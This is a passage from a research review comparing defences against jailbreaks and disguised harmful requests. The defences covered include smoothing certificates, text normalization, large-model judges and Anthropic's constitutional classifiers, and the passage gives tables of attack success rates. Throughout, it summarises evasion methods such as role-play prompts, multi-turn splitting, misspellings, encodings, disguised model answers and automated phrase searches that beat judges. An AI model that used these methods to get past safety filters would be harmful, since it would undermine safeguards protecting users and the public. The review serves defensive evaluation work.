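| Erase-and-check | 12 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 47.2 |
| DR-Smoothing | 22 | 2 | 12 | 16 | 61.2 |

DR-Smoothing barely reduced the model's usefulness, while SmoothLLM and erase-and-check reduced it by more than a quarter. Erase-and-check blocked the most attacks, although its proof doesn't cover PAIR, which rewrites the whole request. DR-Smoothing took 7.7 seconds per query with ten copies, compared with 0.7 seconds for an undefended model. With two copies it took 1.6 seconds and still kept GCG's success rate on Llama 2 at 1% or less. All four models were old by 2026, so the results may not apply to current ones.

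### When the whole prompt is the attack

GCG leaves a block of gibberish that a defence can damage or erase. Many jailbreaks shared online are fluent text, such as a long role-play in which a character with no rules answers the question. In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of how six defences handle such prompts. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defence assumes and what should happen if the assumption fails.

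SmoothLLM assumes the attack sits in a limited stretch of text and breaks when a few characters change. A role-play keeps its meaning after a few typos, so α should be close to zero for any such prompt that the model would otherwise answer. Erase-and-check assumes that erasing the added tokens leaves a plain harmful request, but a role-play has no separate part to erase. Semantic smoothing assumes a rewrite can break the attack while keeping the meaning, but a role-play works through its meaning, so a rewrite that keeps the meaning also keeps the attack. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill the gaps before a vote, and a model that fills them well reconstructs the attack.

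The table gives the attack success rate in percent against these four defences, as measured by Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta. Human annotators checked some of its labels.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Semantic smoothing | Self-denoised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 (30B) | 56 | 49 | 43 | 62.5 | 28 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 24 | 38 | 20 | 32 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 0 | 4 | 11 | 1.5 | 0 |
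| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 3.1 (32B) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 (35B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 16.00 | 10.66 |

SmoothLLM, which had nearly eliminated GCG attacks on older models, gave no protection on average. Neither did erase-and-check, whose mean success rate was 13.16% whether it erased a tenth or half of the prompt. The fifth defence, a filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability, detected no attacks in 3,000 trials because the prompts were ordinary English.

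Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make models less safe. Their main example is Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. They suggest that typos disturb the surface features that trigger a refusal, which is plausible. But the rise has a p-value of about 0.03, and they compared 30 pairs of model and defence without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

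Erase-and-check is a filter that can only block prompts, so it can't make a model answer something it would have refused. DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 11% with the filter is therefore probably due to random variation between runs or errors by the judge. If variation alone can produce 11 points, most of the differences in the table mean little. The evidence that these defences don't reliably stop fluent attacks is stronger than the evidence that they cause harm.

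The choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence. Four models refused all 100 prompts even without a defence. That protection didn't extend to requests split over four messages, which succeeded in 42% of 6,000 conversations overall and in 76% of those with DeepSeek's model. The sixth defence, a monitor that reads the growing conversation, flagged only 12% of the successful attacks. Pratap and colleagues didn't run these conversations without the monitor, so its effect on the success rate is unknown.

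### Misspelling the request itself

None of the published certificates for chat models reliably covers a request whose own words are misspelt. SmoothLLM's proof concerns an attack string that is separate from the request, and a request disguised by misspelling has no such string. The random typos that SmoothLLM adds don't restore the original spelling either. They may make the text unreadable, but an attacker can choose misspellings that the model reads easily, and SmoothLLM works best with models that read damaged text well.

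SmoothLLM resembles the Best-of-N attack because both send the model many random variations of one request, though SmoothLLM goes with the majority result while the attacker needs only one success. Voting protects well as long as the model refuses most misspelt versions, but the formula can't show whether it will.

Erase-and-check can undo additions but not replacements. If a spammer writes "cla1m your free prize", erasing the damaged word leaves "your free prize", which the filter may or may not flag. The proof does cover extra symbols inserted into a word if the tokenizer keeps each symbol as a separate token, because erasing them restores the original text. It does not cover a symbol that merges with neighbouring letters into a new token. The program also has to allow for scattered additions, which took 28 seconds per prompt for only six tokens.

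The method of Cheng and colleagues comes closest to covering typos, because a misspelt word can count as a replaced token. But their proof compares texts token by token, and most misspellings have more tokens than the original word, so it rarely applies. DR-Smoothing might correct the spelling when it rewrites the prompt, but its guarantee depends on how often that happens, which Lin and colleagues didn't measure for disguised requests.

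An operator who wants a proof that covers changed letters in a request therefore still has to use a method built for classifiers. CERT-ED can run on a guard classifier in front of a chatbot of any size, though its certified radius is of little use for short requests. It guarantees only the guard classifier's decision, so the chatbot itself is as easy to fool as before.

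## Normalization, larger judges and output checks as alternatives

Without a certificate, an operator can still defend against obfuscation by undoing the disguise before the text reaches the filter, using a larger model as the filter, or checking the chatbot's answer as well as the request. These methods have no proof of robustness, so the evidence for them comes from tests against disguises that somebody thought to try. But they also work on short messages, where certificates guarantee almost nothing.

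### Undoing the disguise first

Normalization converts unusual characters into ordinary ones before a filter reads the text. It mostly applies fixed rules, such as replacing a letter from another alphabet with the ordinary letter it resembles, whereas a spell-checker guesses which word the writer meant.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, measured how much normalization helps a small filter. Their Polish safety classifier has 124 million parameters, about as many as the RoBERTa model that CERT-ED certifies, and checks each text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Their normalizer replaces look-alike Greek and Cyrillic letters, rejoins words with spaces between their letters, shortens runs of repeated letters, and turns digits back into the letters they stand for. It leaves numbers, web addresses and email addresses alone.

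They disguised the 520 prompts of Gadzi Język, a Polish collection of harmful requests, in six ways, and ran the classifier with and without the normalizer. The table gives the macro F1 score and the percentage of labels that the disguise changed. For each category, F1 combines the share of flagged texts that belong there with the share of that category's texts that the classifier finds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Macro F1 is the plain average over the five categories. It was 0.496 on undisguised prompts.

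| Disguise | Macro F1 | Macro F1, normalized | Labels changed | Labels changed, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Digits for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6 | 3.0 |
| Missing accents | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4 | 7.8 |
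| Mean | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7 | 3.0 |

The normalizer recovered about three quarters of the lost F1 on average, and about two thirds when digits replaced letters. It needed no retraining. The changed labels are better evidence than the F1 scores, because nearly all the prompts concern crime and some of the other categories have very few examples, so a few labels can change the average a lot.

The collection also contains almost no harmless text, so the test shows that normalization helps the filter keep flagging harmful prompts, but not whether normalization causes false alarms. At the same settings, the filter already wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless sentences in a Polish hate-speech test. A filter that flags text so readily will probably still catch some harmful prompts when they are disguised.

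Górski and colleagues warn that their measurement is "a partly closed loop", because they trained the classifier on three of the six disguises and the normalizer reversed changes they had made themselves. They claim only that it works against the kinds of obfuscation they can generate, not against an adaptive attacker. On the heavy combination, the closest their test comes to a determined attacker, the normalizer recovered only about half of the loss.

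An adaptive attacker can use characters that the rules don't list, or ambiguous ones that they do. The digit 1 can stand for "i" or "l", so a rule that always picks "i" turns "he1p" into "heip". Stricter rules also damage innocent text. Replacing every Cyrillic letter would garble a message in Russian. Górski and colleagues didn't restore missing accents, since that means guessing. The Polish word "sad" means "orchard", but it could also be "sąd" ("court") with its accent missing.

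The timing of normalization also matters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which concerns a detector of machine-written text, reports that normalization worked as a defence when the detector was in use. Normalizing the training text as well did harm, because it removed the disguised examples the detector could have learnt from. The detector's first version normalized at both stages, and the later one trains on raw text.

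### Asking a larger model

A large judge doesn't need a rule for each disguise, because it can often work out the intended word from the context. It can still fail, as did the 12 large models that Wang and colleagues tested on disguised Chinese. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared six judges on encoded English requests. Five were general-purpose language models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three versions of GLM, an open model. The sixth was TypeSafe AI's Jev, a specialized judge that only returns probabilities for answers to questions the operator has fixed in advance.

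Each judge received 100 harmful requests in plain English and in five other forms: a Chinese translation, digits in place of letters, invisible characters between the letters, look-alike letters, and base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits. The attack success rate is the share of requests that a judge flagged in plain English but not in the altered form.

The Chinese translations got past the six judges at rates of 8% to 14%, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the test can't rank the judges on them. Among the other four encodings, base64 and digits got past Jev most often, at 10% and 9%. Jev was the only judge that caught every request with look-alike letters.

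These rates come from small samples. Jev flagged 79 of the plain requests, so 9% is seven requests, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 15%. When the observed rate is zero, Li and colleagues' resampling method gives an interval of 0 to 0, but with 79 requests the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. The language models' decisions also vary between runs. When Li and colleagues resent the same plain request, the five general-purpose judges changed their decision 5% to 9% of the time, against 1% for Jev. Some of those changes were between degrees of strictness and didn't let a request through, but an encoding that succeeds 8% of the time isn't far above this noise.

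The next table shows how the judges performed on the 100 plain harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, and their median time per decision.

| Judge | Harmful requests flagged (%) | Harmless requests flagged (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79 (71–87) | 27 (19–36) | 0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 (71–87) | 15 (9–22) | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81 (73–88) | 17 (10–25) | 3.9 |
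| GLM-5.3 | 88 (82–95) | 12 (6–19) | 11.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81 (72–88) | 9 (4–15) | 8.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 89 (83–95) | 12 (6–19) | 23.9 |

The judges missed 11% to 21% of the undisguised harmful requests. Replacing letters with digits added seven misses to Jev's original 21. Rewording was far more effective than encoding against some judges. When one added sentence narrowed the request to a general explanation, GPT-6 Astra let through 56% of the requests it had previously flagged, and Jev let through 9%. Li and colleagues point out that letting such a message through isn't necessarily a mistake, since a general explanation may do little harm.

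These results don't show that large judges read disguised text better than small guard classifiers do, because the small ones were barely tested on it. Li and colleagues also ran two classifiers from Meta, but neither can answer the set of questions they used for harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, was tested on only one encoding, look-alike letters in phishing emails, and their discussion of the results doesn't mention how it did. Prompt Guard 2 wasn't tested on any. Its two versions have 86 million and 22 million parameters, which makes them the closest in size to the classifiers that have certificates. Llama Guard 3 was, however, easy to fool with normally spelled text. Adding a sentence that claimed the email was a training example made it miss 62% of the phishing emails it had caught, while the general-purpose judges missed between 0% and 28%.

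A larger model isn't clearly a better judge of undisguised text. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose models and dedicated guards on the same items. The general-purpose models missed 18% of harmful items on average and wrongly flagged 33% of harmless ones. WildGuard, a guard with 7 billion parameters, did better on both counts (11% and 13%), while Llama Guard 3 missed 35% but wrongly flagged only 5%. Some guards may have had an advantage because their training data included some of the test items. *BELLS-O* (2026) found little difference in detection. Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, caught 94.9% of harmful inputs, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, with about 120 billion, caught 93.5%, both with under 1% false alarms. If larger judges have an advantage that justifies their cost, it is probably on disguised text, which these comparisons didn't test.

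Speed is the more obvious reason small filters persist. Jev took 0.7 seconds to decide, while the language models took about 4 to 24 seconds. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, because Li and colleagues reached the language models through a relay service and had them write out their probabilities. In *BELLS-O*, gpt-oss-120b took 724 milliseconds and the leading specialized guards took under 250. But even a half-second difference per message matters to a chat service, and *BELLS-O* gives latency as the practical reason to prefer a specialized guard. The 2026 survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* likewise attributes the development of specialized moderation models to cost, latency and the need to follow a particular policy strictly.

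A judge's speed also helps attackers. Li and colleagues ran an automated search that kept adding phrases to a flagged request until the judge let it through. The whole search took about 200 seconds and cost about five cents against Jev, and took about 1,600 seconds against GPT-6 Astra. It got 5 of 50 flagged requests past Jev and 11 past GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Checking the answer

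A chatbot usually answers a misspelt request in ordinary spelling, so a filter that checks the answer doesn't have to handle the misspellings. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Anthropic with one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Both are language models fine-tuned on artificial examples, which another model generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

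After every token of the answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as this estimate passes a threshold. The user still sees the text before that point, and Sharma and colleagues found that this text was harmful in about 1.2% of 10,000 attempts.

The main evaluation used automated jailbreak attempts on ten questions about chemical weapons. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by its safety training, 86% of the attempts succeeded. With both classifiers added, fewer than 5% did. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

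The output classifier provided only a small part of that protection. On a sample of prompts from people Anthropic had paid to attack an earlier version, the attack success rate was 14% with safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The earlier version was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An estimated 183 active participants spent several thousand hours attacking it, and none got detailed answers to all ten test questions. They tried encodings, among many other things, but the most successful participants mainly reworded questions to sound harmless or drew out very long answers that scored well because of their length.

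Sharma and colleagues also trained such classifiers in five sizes on the same data and found that robustness rose with size. Larger input classifiers also degraded less on disguises they hadn't been trained on. More training data helped, and adding more kinds of transformed text, such as translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques, generally did too. This matches Huang and colleagues' finding with CERT-ED that training on damaged text protected the classifier well beyond its certified radius.

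Output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar disguises than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest this is because only the requests were unfamiliar, while the answers looked much like those in training. They also think that some of the unfamiliar disguises made the model's answers worse and more suspicious-looking.

An attacker can respond by having the model disguise its answer too. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that people got past Anthropic's 2025 system this way. Some disguised answers make sense only to a reader who has seen the request, so a classifier that reads the answer alone can't recognise the content. Other attackers scattered a request over a long, harmless-looking text so that the input classifier missed it. Both methods make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science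 questions, fell from 74% to 32% under one attack of this kind and to 49% under another. But the loss varied, and an attacker might find a disguise that weakens the model less.

Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request that led to it. They then reduced the compute it needs with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of values the chatbot already computes while writing. The table compares the four systems. A serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

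| System | Serious breaches | Attack prompts | Added computation (2025 system = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that reading the request and answer together makes the system more robust, because it roughly halved the number of breaches per prompt. The first two rows are weak evidence for this. If both systems were equally easy to breach, the second would still have had two or fewer of the 15 breaches about a quarter of the time. The last three systems all read the request and answer together, and combined they had 8 breaches in 993,000 prompts. If reading them together made no difference, a result like this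 would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. But the systems also differed in other ways, including which chatbot they protected.

The 2026 two-stage cascade can be broken too. Experts working outside the paid programme found jailbreaks that worked on all the questions, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The probe may also be sensitive to spelling, since *Latent Undertow* describes ordinary typos breaking detectors of this type, but the second-stage classifier doesn't depend on the chatbot's internal values.

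A more basic limit is that output checks need a model's answer to check. A game's chat filter or an email provider's spam filter checks messages between people, so misspelling hides their content as well as it did before. Anthropic's tests also covered only weapons-related questions, where harmful answers contain specific technical content, while abuse can consist of a few words.

### What a certificate would add

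If the normalizer turns two texts into the same string, the classifier must give them the same label, however many characters differ. That is why look-alike letters changed none of the labels in the Polish test. This guarantee covers only the substitutions in the normalizer's rules.

A certificate could cover some of the changes that normalization misses. If the normalizer treats each word separately, changing one word of the message changes at most one word of the normalized text, so a CERT-ED certificate computed on the normalized text also holds for the message as it arrived. "Cla1m y0ur fr33 pr1ze n0w" would become ordinary text and use up none of the radius, whereas without normalization it would use up five words. This combination seems the most promising use of a certificate for long emails, but Górski and colleagues didn't try it. Rules that rejoin spaced-out words would need a separate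 proof, because they look at several words at once. The combination doesn't help with short messages, since the prize message and the theatre's message are still one word apart.

Larger judges are harder to certify. Running thousands of passes per message would be slow and expensive, and a general-purpose judge that gives different answers for identical text has no fixed label to certify. Taking a vote over a few runs would make its decisions steadier, even without a proof.

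For output checks, a certificate would guarantee that the filter still blocks a harmful answer after a few edits. But attackers instead have the model write the answer in another form, which can change nearly every word. Certification would also take far more computation. CERT-ED's copies keep about a tenth of the words, so 5,000 of them amount to about 500 times the original text. If computation grows in proportion to length, certifying the decisions of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers would take more than 100 times as much computation as the chatbot itself (500 × 23.7%).

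### What providers say they use

Published accounts of working moderation systems describe other defences. Anthropic bases the claims in its two papers on attack tests and paid attackers, and it ran the 2026 system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to measure how much the system would refuse. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI also filters in two tiers, with a fast classifier that recognises sensitive topics and a more compute-intensive check that runs only when necessary. According to the survey of abuse detection, Meta trained Llama Guard on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples. TypeSafe AI warns in its documentation that hostile text can change Jev's answers, but Li and colleagues note that the documentation gives no measurements.

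None of these accounts mentions a robustness certificate. They cover only a few companies, and companies don't publish everything. Sharma and colleagues, for example, say they left out details to keep their system secure. A provider could be using certificates without saying so, but this is unlikely for chatbots at present, given the requirements that Sharma and colleagues set for a usable safeguard. A safeguard has to refuse few legitimate requests, add little computation or delay, and adapt quickly to new attacks. Today's certificates add far too much computation or delay, while Anthropic's own changes between 2025 and 2026 cut the computation per message to less than a twentieth of what it was.
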